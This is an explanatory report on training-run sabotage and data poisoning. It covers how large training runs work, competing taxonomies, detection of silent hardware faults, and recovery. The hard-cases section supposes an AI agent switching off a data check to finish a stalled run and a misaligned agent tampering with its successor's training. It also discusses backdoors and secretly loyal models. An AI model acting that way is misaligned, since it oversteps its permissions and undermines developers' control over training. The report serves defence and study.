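# Training-run sabotage and data poisoning: definition, detection and recovery

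## How a large training run works and where it can be corrupted

Training-run sabotage and data poisoning are deliberate, unauthorised ways of corrupting how an AI model learns. A saboteur interferes with the code, hardware, settings or weights of a training run, the long computation that produces a model. A poisoner plants or alters some of the training data. Either can produce a model that performs worse than it should, or one that behaves normally until a particular cue appears.

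A modern language model is a network of simple computing nodes, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one node acts on another. Training finds these numbers from examples, and nobody writes them by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, this separates such models from conventionally engineered software. Most companies keep the details of their training runs private, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models from the first web crawl to the final release. The flagship, the largest of the six, has 379 billion weights.

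### From raw data to release

A large training run starts with collecting text and discarding much of it. The K2 Team combined large web crawls with curated sources such as Wikipedia, court opinions, patents and scientific papers. Filtering software removed unwanted languages and web addresses, page clutter, low-quality documents, personal information and duplicates. Automatic classifiers then sorted 7.75 billion web documents, totaling 6.75 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), into five quality tiers. No team can read that much text, so the developers read random samples, and they report that this exposed many faults in their pipelines.

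Much of the training text, about 10 trillion tokens, was synthetic, meaning that software, mostly other AI models, had produced it. For instance, two models from other developers wrote solutions to millions of mathematics problems. The team left most of this material unchecked because it reasoned that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps. This is sensible when the errors are accidental, but it also makes the new model depend on the soundness of the older ones.

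Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing power. The model learns general knowledge and a command of language by repeatedly predicting the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for leading models. The K2 flagship was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps, then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

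Pretraining produces a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that such a model treats an instruction as text to continue, not as a request. Post-training changes this in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example questions with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second network trained on human rankings to predict which answers people prefer. Whoever controls the scoring can therefore influence how the model behaves. The K2 Team trained five separate specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model in a few minutes, and finished with a round of supervised fine-tuning, all in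 about 13 days.

Developers also evaluate the model during these stages. The team tested knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following after each part of the later training, and checked the finished models for safety. It then published the weights, along with 380 intermediate copies and 23 compressed builds for smaller machines. Many companies instead keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

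### A single training step

Each training step begins with a batch of text, which for the K2 flagship meant 4,096 passages of 8,192 tokens. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Software then computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability given to each token that actually came next and averaging over the batch. The loss would be zero for perfect prediction and about 12.4 for assigning equal probability to all of the model's 250,624 possible tokens. Near the end of the flagship's first phase, the loss averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 per cent on the correct token.

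The software then works out the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Last, it moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

**new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient**

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and for the flagship it peaked at 0.00014. Real runs refine the basic update formula. The K2 Team's optimizer, the routine that applies the update, used running averages of recent gradients instead of only the latest gradient, so each step also depended on earlier ones. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which a run can resume, normally holds these averages as well as the weights.

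Post-training adjusts the weights in the same way but with a different objective. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the prediction loss on example responses, and reinforcement learning raises the expected reward (*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, 2026).

Since each step is small, one bad step often does no harm, and later gradients pull the weights back. At one point in the flagship's run, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a biology model, checked for hidden damage by testing checkpoints from before and after each prominent loss spike. Each pair performed about equally well on data held back from training.

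Other errors carry forward because each step starts from the state the previous step left. Near step 199,555 of the flagship's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, far worse than random guessing. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss jumped again at nearly the same place. Six resumed attempts got as far as step 199,538, and five of them failed there. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run then restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 and got past the spikes only after a rollback to step 200,000. None of this suggests an intruder. The team guesses that spikes persisted so late in its runs because it had held the learning rate at its peak for so long.

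*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism. It reports that spikes came back later even after training returned to an earlier state and skipped the batches with unusually high loss. The paper takes this as a sign that the instability was in the weights and the optimizer's averages, not in any one batch. Not every spike justifies going back. For *K2-V2* (2025), an earlier model, the developers rolled back only wide spikes, because they had seen that these sometimes hurt the model's later performance.

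Some problems also don't show up in the loss. Partway through the later training of a smaller K2 model, scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by about 28 percentage points and scores on a mathematics test by about 15, with no spike in the loss. Both had recovered by the next checkpoint that the team tested. The loss is an average over millions of tokens, so behaviour that appears only on rare inputs barely changes it.

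### Many chips, one job

The flagship's finished weights take up 758 gigabytes, and each chip the K2 Team used has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the chips have to share the work. Each one handles part of the batch and part of the model, and at every step they combine their gradients so that they all continue from the same weights. According to *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures in such clusters, a step is only as fast as its slowest participant and stops if one drops out. Combining gradients also spreads errors. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update for every machine. This can happen without an attacker. Silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, interrupted one Meta run six times in 54 days, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

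Breakdowns are routine. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in those 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the cluster-software company Lablup, describes a smaller system of 504 chips, where a run stopped abnormally about every 56 hours. During pretraining, the system saved a checkpoint roughly every 2.2 hours. An abnormal stop erased about an hour of progress on average, and reloading at a restart took about half an hour more.

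Saving frequent checkpoints takes little time but a lot of storage. On the cluster that Lablup studied, each save wrote about 1.3 terabytes, and use of the storage system more than doubled in 55 days. Developers therefore delete old checkpoints. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, but over time it kept only a subset, usually one for every 5,000 steps. This works for ordinary faults, which are usually noticed within hours. If corruption is discovered months later, developers can return only to the checkpoints they kept, and the nearest clean one may be from thousands of steps before the damage began.

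Engineers also often change runs on purpose, tuning performance, changing settings and swapping in new data while the model is still learning. Across three months of training jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data, 17 per cent of all the incidents they recorded. One job on about 1,000 chips went through 28 runs in ten days, some ended by faults and others by deliberate adjustments. An unauthorised change would therefore be one among many authorised ones.

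### What needs protecting, and from whom

Information security distinguishes three properties that an attacker can violate. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and copying checkpoints out of the cluster without permission violates it. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data, code or weights without permission, so slipping altered documents into a training set violates it. Availability means that systems work when people need them, so taking the data centre offline halfway through a run violates it.

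Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that integrity gets too little attention compared with availability and confidentiality. Outages cost a company revenue at once, so the market already rewards availability, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for keeping weights secret. They know of no equivalent for integrity. Integrity is hard to protect partly because many separate things have to stay intact and many people can reach them.

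| What must stay intact | What depends on it | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | What the model can learn | For web pages, their owners and editors until the crawler copies them; after that, data engineers. For post-training data, mostly staff and suppliers |
| Filters and data mix | Which documents reach the model, and in what proportion | Data engineers |
| Training code and settings, including the scoring in reinforcement learning | How each step turns data into weights | Model and infrastructure engineers; authors of the outside software they use |
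| Hardware results | The arithmetic of every step | Nobody, by design; cluster operators and suppliers control the machines |
| Checkpoints | The state from which a run resumes | The training software writes them; engineers and storage administrators with write access can replace them |
| Released weights | What users run | The developer's release staff; with open weights, anyone can alter a copy and pass it on |

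The first row is the most relevant to outside attackers. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker can try to tamper with public pretraining data without access to the company, but can't control whether the material survives filtering. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so changing it generally requires inside access. User feedback is an exception, because it comes from outside and some developers train on it.

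Inside the company, the usual defence is to divide these rights. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from an open software-security community, recommends separate environments for the engineers who prepare data and those who train the model, so that access to the first does not give access to the second. It also advises developers to have different people write, review and deploy the material that shapes behaviour in post-training, including reward functions. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires separate environments in which people have only the access their work needs. It also defines a data custodian role for whoever controls permissions and the integrity of the data. One organisation may hold several of the standard's roles, and in a small team one engineer may well be able to change most of the items in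 the table.

Crude tampering with the weights should be fairly easy to catch. Adding random noise, for example, would raise the loss, which developers routinely log at each checkpoint. In a shorter essay on the same subject, Banerjee adds that he would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped checking the logged loss.

### Why nobody can read a model like a program

If someone adds a line that makes a program treat one user differently, a reviewer can find it by reading the code or comparing it with the previous version. A model's weights contain no such line, and training adjusts weights throughout the network, so two checkpoints differ almost everywhere even if nothing has gone wrong between them. Poisoned examples can change what a model does and, as Banerjee and Aarne put it, leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the result.

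A reviewer also cannot examine post-training separately, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the common view of post-training as a thin layer of manners over a neutral core for this reason. Developers can remove external filters from a model, but they cannot remove what it learned in post-training in the same way.

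Investigators are therefore left with indirect methods, either questioning the model and studying its answers or searching the weights for patterns associated with malicious behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne consider both badly underdeveloped. File checks are far more mature. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file, for the model components they hand to others. A user who gets the hash from a trustworthy source can confirm that the weights are the ones the developer released. This check doesn't detect poisoning during training, because the developer computes the hash afterwards.

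## What counts as training-run sabotage and data poisoning

Changes made before a model's release are harder to judge than changes to a released file, because training consists of changes and most of them are legitimate. An event counts as training-run sabotage or data poisoning when it meets four conditions:

- Something in the training process or the training data changed.
- Nobody with authority over the training run approved the change.
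- Whoever made the change made it deliberately.
- The purpose was to affect the model or the run.

Such an event is data poisoning if someone changed the data, and training-run sabotage if they changed anything else in the run. The purpose does not have to be malicious. If an engineer secretly adds a favourite dataset to a run, hoping to improve the model, that meets all four conditions. This is much milder than an attack by a foreign state, but the developer still ends up with a model trained on material nobody approved.

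### Why each condition is there

The definition requires a change because otherwise any model that behaved suspiciously would look sabotaged. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a test in which eight leading models gave advice about an investment. The experimenters varied two sentences in the instructions, which stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The models' recommendations leaned towards their supervisor's personal interests, although nobody had told them to serve those interests. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that one deployed model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Someone could have planted a habit like that, but the habit alone does not show that anyone did.

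Without the condition on authority, ordinary engineering, including the thousands of manual restarts at ByteDance, would count as an attack, and so would security testing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading models. The condition excludes such an exercise from the definition if the developer has agreed to it.

Sabotage and poisoning are deliberate, which separates them from accidents with similar results. One such accident is model collapse, in which a model deteriorates because it learned from the output of earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that collapse and poisoning both produce abnormal outputs through poor training data, but that generally collapse comes from natural drift in the data and poisoning comes from an adversary. Engineers have to repair the pipeline in either case, but after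 an attack they also have to find out what else the attacker touched.

Not every source consistently separates deliberate poisoning from accidental contamination. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines poisoning as manipulation, yet its examples include users who unknowingly enter confidential information and training data that nobody verified. OWASP's longer guide to development-time threats is stricter, treating false information that reached a training set by accident as a real risk but not a security matter.

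Intent is also the hardest condition to establish. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), poisoned data is hard to tell from a noisy collection of text, and its effects are hard to tell from those of badly tuned training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites a stronger result that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Investigators will therefore often need evidence from outside the model, such as access logs, accounts or messages, to prove intent. Until they have it, they can only call the event suspected poisoning or sabotage.

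The requirement that sabotage be aimed at the run excludes intrusions that disturb it only as a side effect. Suppose an intruder installs cryptocurrency-mining software on a training cluster, which slows the run. The change was unauthorised and deliberate, but the intruder wanted money and would have been just as happy with any other computers. By contrast, someone who set out to delay the run has a reason to try again another way.

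Some definitions extend beyond training. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) includes the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories", and OWASP includes documents that an application looks up and adds to a user's prompt. Altering such documents can distort answers, but the distortion stops once the operator removes them, whereas a model trained on them may keep what it learned. The four conditions cover only training.

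### How published schemes divide the attacks

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks by their effect on the model. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. In model subversion, the attacker embeds behaviour that makes the model itself serve the attacker's interests. Subversion ranges from a systematic political bias, through backdoors, to secret loyalties, in which the model schemes on the attacker's behalf without a trigger. They say an attacker may use the same method to plant a backdoor or a secret loyalty. The two differ mainly in how capable the model is, because only a capable model can make its own plans and adapt them to avoid discovery.

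Kwon and colleagues define secret loyalty more broadly. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises their account, in which someone has intentionally caused the model to advance a particular party's interests and has not disclosed this. Kwon and colleagues place such models on two scales. The first runs from models that respond to a narrow trigger to models that continuously assess their situation, and the second runs from models that take a single predetermined action to models that choose their own actions. A simple backdoor that favours some party is then the crudest kind of secret loyalty. This broader definition seems more useful to an investigator, who will rarely know at the outset how much judgement the model is exercising.

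NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. NIST classes any attack during training as a poisoning attack. If the attack makes the model worse at everything, NIST calls it an availability violation, because users can no longer rely on the service. If it makes the model produce what the attacker wants, NIST calls it an integrity violation, which is narrower than the usual sense of integrity, where any unauthorised change counts as a violation. NIST also distinguishes targeted poisoning, which changes a model's answers on a few chosen inputs, from backdoor poisoning, which changes the answer whenever the input contains a trigger.

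OWASP's guide first classifies attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the data, the development environment, or a model that the victim obtains from a supplier. It then divides data poisoning by effect. Targeted poisoning causes unwanted responses to specific inputs, and sabotage causes them on regular inputs. So the word "sabotage" has three meanings in this literature. If an attacker poisons a model so that its ordinary answers have a political slant, OWASP calls this sabotage, and Banerjee and Aarne call it subversion. Under the four conditions it is data poisoning, because the attacker worked through the data.

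| Event | Banerjee and Aarne | NIST | OWASP | Four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data makes the model worse at everything | Model sabotage | Availability violation | Sabotage by data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Poisoned data plants a backdoor | Model subversion | Integrity violation | Targeted data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Poisoned data slants ordinary answers | Model subversion | Integrity violation | Sabotage by data poisoning | Data poisoning |
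| Altered training code changes what the model learns | Bugs in training infrastructure are out of scope | Poisoning through control of source code, listed only for predictive AI | Development-environment model poisoning | Training-run sabotage |
| Interference slows the run and leaves the model intact | Out of scope | No category | No category | Training-run sabotage |

The schemes agree that general degradation is easier to catch than a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne expect capability tests to reveal it, and NIST expects ordinary performance measures to do so because the drop is large. A small drop is harder to catch. *Extending the Formalism* measures the effect of poisoning by comparing the model with a similar one trained on clean data, but a company that trains a single flagship model has no such model for comparison.

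The last two rows of the table show a gap. Banerjee and Aarne exclude attacks that introduce bugs or inefficiencies into training infrastructure to slow AI development, though they consider them "quite plausible", especially in an arms race between the United States and China. The exclusion suits a study of compromised models, but it leaves out attackers who only want to cause delay. Such an attacker might set a developer back by weeks of work on tens of thousands of chips without leaving a compromised model to test, so the evidence would be in the cluster's records. The exclusion also covers bugs that change the weights, so it leaves out some attacks on the model too.

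The other two schemes, from NIST and OWASP, do not fill the gap. NIST leaves attacks on the computing platform to conventional cybersecurity. It lists control of source code as a possible attacker capability for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), but not for generative AI, which includes language models. OWASP covers code, settings and software libraries, but only where the attacker manipulates them to alter the model's behaviour. Conventional security teams would still treat deliberate disruption of a cluster as an attack, but they lack a shared term that connects it to the training run.

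OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of risks for language-model applications in August. According to SC Media, data and model poisoning is still one category and supply chain risks are another, so a poisoned model from an outside supplier could reasonably fit either.

### Hard cases

An artist who slightly alters her own pictures before posting them, so that any image model trained on them learns the wrong thing, is poisoning data, even though she has every right to alter them. Her changes are "unauthorised" because the developer, who has authority over the training run, never approved them. If "unauthorised" instead meant that a person had no right to change the file, the definition would exclude her, but it would also exclude anyone who poisons web data by publishing it on a site they own. Calling her alterations data poisoning does not imply that she did anything wrong. If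 the developer took her pictures without permission, many people would call it self-defence, and whether it is lawful is a separate question.

Serving junk to scrapers counts as poisoning only if the website's owner intends to damage the models that train on it. Another owner might serve identical pages just to keep crawlers away from the real articles or to save on traffic. The developer should discard the junk in either case, but an owner who wants to damage models has a reason to respond when the developer's filters improve.

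Propaganda is harder to classify because its publishers may have several audiences in mind. Hershkovitz includes the Pravda Network among his cases of data poisoning. This Russian-linked operation placed manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia, from which developers may later collect training data. The content could therefore reach models, but this does not show that the publishers were aiming at them, and Hershkovitz notes that ideological editing of Wikipedia and manipulation of search rankings are older than language models. The operation was poisoning if models were one of its intended audiences, even a minor one. If it wrote only for human readers, a crawler that picked up its articles collected false data by accident. Internal plans would settle whether models were an intended audience, and a huge output with hardly any human readers would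 strongly suggest that they were.

Secretly training a model to be loyal to an executive can count as sabotage even if the executive who orders it appears to have the authority to do so. Kwon and colleagues name an executive at an AI company as one of the parties that a secretly loyal model might serve. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Their definition of integrity excludes "secret or unauthorized" modifications, so secrecy alone is enough to violate it. The four conditions give nearly the same result if authority means approval through the organisation's own procedures by people who know what they are approving. An order that would fail if the reviewers found out about it is then unauthorised, whatever the rank of the person who gave it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that security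 against secret loyalties should hold even against senior executives.

This reading excludes a hidden loyalty that the board and all the reviewers knowingly approve and keep from customers, because nobody has acted without the company's authority. Kwon and colleagues would still call it a secret loyalty, because their definition depends on whether the loyalty is disclosed to operators, auditors and users. In that case, the company is deceiving its customers, and its internal security team is the wrong body to catch it. The law is unsettled even for employees acting alone. Banerjee and Aarne expect US prosecutors to rely mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act where no foreign government is involved. As far as they know, no court has tested whether that law applies to staff who subvert a model through legitimate access.

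The word "deliberately" is harder to apply to an AI agent. Suppose a developer tells an agent to finish a stalled run, and the agent switches off a data check that keeps stopping the run. Investigators can ask whether the agent made the change as a step towards its goal or through a malfunction, without deciding whether it has intentions in the human sense. Here, it was a step towards the goal. If the agent's permissions covered the data check, this was a bad decision within its authority, and whoever set the permissions should reconsider them. If the agent got around a restriction, its action meets all four conditions, even though its only aim was to finish the task. Banerjee and Aarne describe a more serious version, in which a misaligned agent tampers with the training of its successor so that the new model shares its goals.

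The last case is a swap of weights. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about an adversary who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes its weights for the legitimate ones, which OWASP counts as development-environment model poisoning. If the attacker replaces a checkpoint in the middle of a run, training continues from the attacker's weights, so the swap is training-run sabotage. If the attacker replaces the finished weights, the run and its data are unchanged, so the swap is tampering with a release. That is much easier to fix, because the developer may still have the originals and a signed hash will expose the substitute. But if another company downloads the substitute and trains it further, the weights are an input to that company's training run, which is compromised from the start.

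### Should this be a separate category?

A separate category is worth having only if it changes what people do. The argument that it does has four premises.

The first premise is that an adversary adapts. An attacker who learns about a filter can design the next attempt to get past it, whereas a faulty chip does not change in response to its owner's tests. For this reason, OWASP warns that standard data quality checks, which look for mistakes, are not sufficient against malicious changes. NIST describes a similar problem in the related field of defending finished models against inputs designed to fool them. Researchers repeatedly published defences that they had tested against fairly weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke them. The premise holds less well for a crude attacker who tries once, and a poisoned document cannot adapt after its author has published it.

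The second premise is that training stores the harm in the weights, so deleting a poisoned document after training does not remove what the model learned from it. NIST cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training. This premise does not apply to interference that only slows a run, where the developer loses time and money but may well end up with a sound model.

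The remaining two premises are about what happens afterwards. A corrupted model can pass the corruption to models trained from its weights or on its outputs, possibly by other teams. Restoring a backup, the usual remedy for damaged files, only works if somebody knows which backup is clean.

None of these features is unique to AI training. A hidden backdoor in ordinary software, for example, can come from an adaptive attacker and can sit in the backups. Poisoning is unusual because all four can occur together, in an object that nobody can read line by line. If they do, removing the intruder does not end the incident. The developer also needs to have kept old datasets and checkpoints, and to know which later models depend on the damaged one. Sabotage that only delays a run shares just the adaptive attacker, so the case for including it is much weaker. It still makes sense to handle it with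 the rest, because an investigator who finds interference will not know at first whether the aim was to slow the run or to change the model.

A sceptic could reply that security professionals already have the terms "integrity" and "insider threat" and do not need another. OWASP's guidance gives this view some support. According to OWASP, ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, does not explicitly cover development environments, but a management system built on it can cover them if the organisation lists its training data, model parameters and technical documentation as assets to protect. OWASP also judges that the monitoring control in the companion standard, ISO 27002, fully covers watching for suspicious manipulation of data. A new category could even do harm if it led the security team and the training team each to assume that the other was responsible.

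Training-run sabotage and data poisoning should probably be treated as a kind of integrity attack, with separate procedures for finding the damage and recovering from it. Existing controls are largely adequate for prevention, since restricted access, logging and hashes protect a training cluster in much the same way as they protect a payroll system. But "integrity" is a broad term that covers altered log files as well as poisoned datasets, and it gives no guidance on what to do with a model that has already finished training. "Insider threat" excludes an outsider who poisons a public web page, and an insider-threat team that reports to a disloyal executive is badly placed to investigate that executive. Existing standards also offer little guidance on detection. OWASP finds that the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning does not mention ways to detect malicious changes.

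## Telling sabotage from hardware faults and software errors

When a training run goes wrong, the cause is usually an accident. Chips wear out, engineers make mistakes, and training sometimes becomes unstable even when the hardware and code are sound. Silent data corruption and subtle software errors are the accidents easiest to mistake for sabotage, because they can damage a model without producing an error message.

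### Silent data corruption

A chip that causes silent data corruption may still give the right answer almost every time. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one at ByteDance that rarely failed in about 920,000 repetitions of one matrix multiplication. When it did fail, it returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

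Standard monitoring does not reveal such chips. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective chips from ByteDance's clusters and found that their temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same as those of healthy chips. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before installation, and 40 per cent appeared about a year after installation, probably because heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. A chip can therefore become faulty during a training run.

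Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). Meta's count of six interruptions in 54 days leaves out any corruption that did not stop the run. Lei and colleagues also looked for those cases by checking calculations during training at ByteDance. They found 18 incidents on 13 chips in 35 million chip-hours, equivalent to about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 chips. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a loss that was no longer a valid number. At these rates, a three-month run on such a cluster would have about eleven incidents, and without special checks its engineers would notice perhaps two of them.

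### What faulty chips do to a model

Ma and colleagues studied the damage on real faulty hardware. They borrowed 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both servers in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with every operation in a fixed order, so any difference between the two models came from the faulty chips.

In a single training step, the errors were small. The researchers compared the error in the gradient with the correct gradient:

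**relative error = ‖faulty gradient − correct gradient‖ / ‖correct gradient‖**

The double bars stand for the size of a list of numbers, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. The worst server reached 5.1 per cent, and twelve of the fifteen never exceeded 2 per cent. Over a longer stretch of pretraining, the loss on every faulty server was almost identical to the loss on the healthy one, but their weights drifted steadily away from the healthy server's. On one faulty server, the weights matched for 450 steps before drifting.

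Hardware faults can change a model's weights without making the model worse. In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on question-answering tasks. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and changing the order of the training data altered the answers at least as much as the faults did. On one faulty server, however, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model scored zero on a reading test where the healthy server's model scored 91 per cent. Two other servers had similar spikes earlier, but their models recovered.

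In these experiments, each model trained entirely on a single faulty server, whereas a large run combines the gradients of one bad chip with those of thousands of healthy ones. The harm also varies with the model. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, another study of faulty hardware, reports that the harm correlates strongly with how stable the training is.

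Faulty chips are rare and fail unpredictably, so other researchers create artificial faults on healthy ones. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) corrupted some of the arithmetic while training models of three sizes, each on a single chip. A fault began about once every 100 steps and lasted up to five. The table gives the loss on held-out text (lower is better) after 10,000 steps.

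| Model size (weights) | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspicious steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average, or 3,000 to 4,000 of the 10,000 steps in total. For the last column, software checked for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and repeated any suspect step, which slowed training by about 1 per cent. This restored the normal result, but the researchers switched the faults off during the repeat, and a persistently faulty chip might get the step wrong again. They also made faults far more frequent than in real clusters. When they reduced the rate to one step in a thousand, the smallest model ended a 1,000-step run with the same loss as a model trained without faults.

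*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested which faults do lasting harm by corrupting different parts of two small models in 1 per cent of training steps. The largest jumps in the loss mostly faded as training continued. Faults in one part of the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate tokens to one another, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest increase at the end. A developer who investigates only the large spikes may therefore miss the most harmful faults.

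The team then built protections and tested them on two larger models, with 813 bursts of corruption in each run. Under heavy corruption, unprotected training broke down completely, while the protected runs finished with nearly normal results. The protections slowed training by 1.65 per cent on one model and 6.76 per cent on the other. One of the checks caught only 17 of 48 small faults in one model and 7 of 48 in the other. The results probably held up because another protection made the remaining errors less damaging.

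Xia and colleagues also tried the recomputation method from Altenbernd's group on their own faults. Under light corruption, it removed only about 40 per cent of the final damage and slowed training by 11 to 12 per cent instead of 1 per cent. They may have tuned this rival method less well than its inventors would have, but the gap suggests that a detector that works on one kind of fault can do much worse on another.

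### A software error that cost a trillion tokens

Mistakes in code can do similar damage even when every chip works. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from the AI company Hugging Face, traces a problem in training SmolLM3, the company's model with 3 billion weights, to a "subtle tensor parallelism bug". Tensor parallelism means splitting each layer of a model across several chips. Each chip should have had its own random seed, the value from which software generates random numbers, but the code gave them all the same one. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the team noticed after 1 trillion tokens that the model was doing worse than expected, and had to restart the run.

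The model had been learning all along, but less well than it should have. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook, reports that the team caught the problem only because it was rigorously comparing the model's progress. If someone had introduced the same error on purpose, the weights would have looked no different.

The same project also had an accidental slowdown. The data loader, the software that fed text to the chips, built an index that grew during training, and throughput kept dropping until the engineers switched to another loader. Sabotage meant to delay a run could look much the same on a performance chart.

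### How developers watch a run

Besides the loss, developers record the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient. Software can stop the run if either becomes infinite or invalid, and engineers look for sudden jumps. Recording these curves takes almost no extra computation, because training produces the numbers anyway, but most faults don't show up in them. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults into training, the loss revealed 16 per cent of them and the gradient norm 17 per cent, on average more than 100 steps late.

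After a suspicious jump in the loss, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint and run the same steps again. If the problem disappears or moves, a faulty chip is the likely cause. At ByteDance, engineers started ten runs from one checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, then spiked at different steps in several later runs. A code error would normally cause spikes at a consistent point, so the engineers suspected the hardware, and tests confirmed a defective chip. By contrast, the K2 flagship's loss jumped at almost the same step in repeated attempts, which fits an unstable model better than a bad chip.

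Lei and colleagues built a system called Aegis that checks calculations without waiting for a jump. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To check the product of two matrices, A and B, the system adds up each row of the result in two ways:

**(A × B) × 1 = A × (B × 1)**

Here, 1 stands for a column of ones, and multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row. The right-hand side takes far less computation than a full multiplication, and the two sides should be equal apart from small rounding differences. If the gap is too large, Aegis repeats the suspicious part, usually while the chip would otherwise be idle, and compares the two results bit by bit. Training software often computes the same intermediate values twice to save memory, so Aegis also takes a compact fingerprint of each version and checks that the two match. In ByteDance's production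 runs, these checks reduced performance by 0.86 per cent.

Repeating a calculation on the same chip may not reveal a fault, because Zheng and colleagues found that some chips failed in every repetition and others in about one in 100 million repetitions. Their system, SDCHunter, therefore compares machines. It divides the cluster in half, gives both halves the same checkpoint and data, and compares hashes of the numbers that pass between groups of chips. If one group's results differ from the rest, engineers remove that group and resume training within an hour, then look for the individual bad chip offline. SDCHunter found 91 per cent of injected faults, after three steps on average.

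Ordinary diagnostic tests do much worse because many chips fail only on particular inputs. At ByteDance, such tests missed more than 60 per cent of defective chips. When Lei and colleagues ran the chip vendor's tests on eight machines with known faults, the tests identified two.

Hashes can also reveal changes to saved checkpoints. The training software computes a checkpoint's hash when it saves the file and stores the hash elsewhere. If the file's hash is different when the run resumes, the file has changed in storage. As with released weights, a matching hash does not show that the weights were sound when they were saved.

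### What repeatable training would add

Released weights have a fixed hash, but during training the weights change at every step. The correct weights for step 200,000 do not exist until the run computes them, so nobody can publish their hash in advance. An engineer could repeat the computation and compare the results, but in ordinary training two fault-free runs end up with slightly different weights.

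Rounding can give two otherwise identical training runs different weight hashes. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. When thousands of chips add up their gradients, even an ordinary fault such as a failed network card can change the order. A difference in one digit of one weight changes the hash completely, so a mismatch does not show that anything is wrong.

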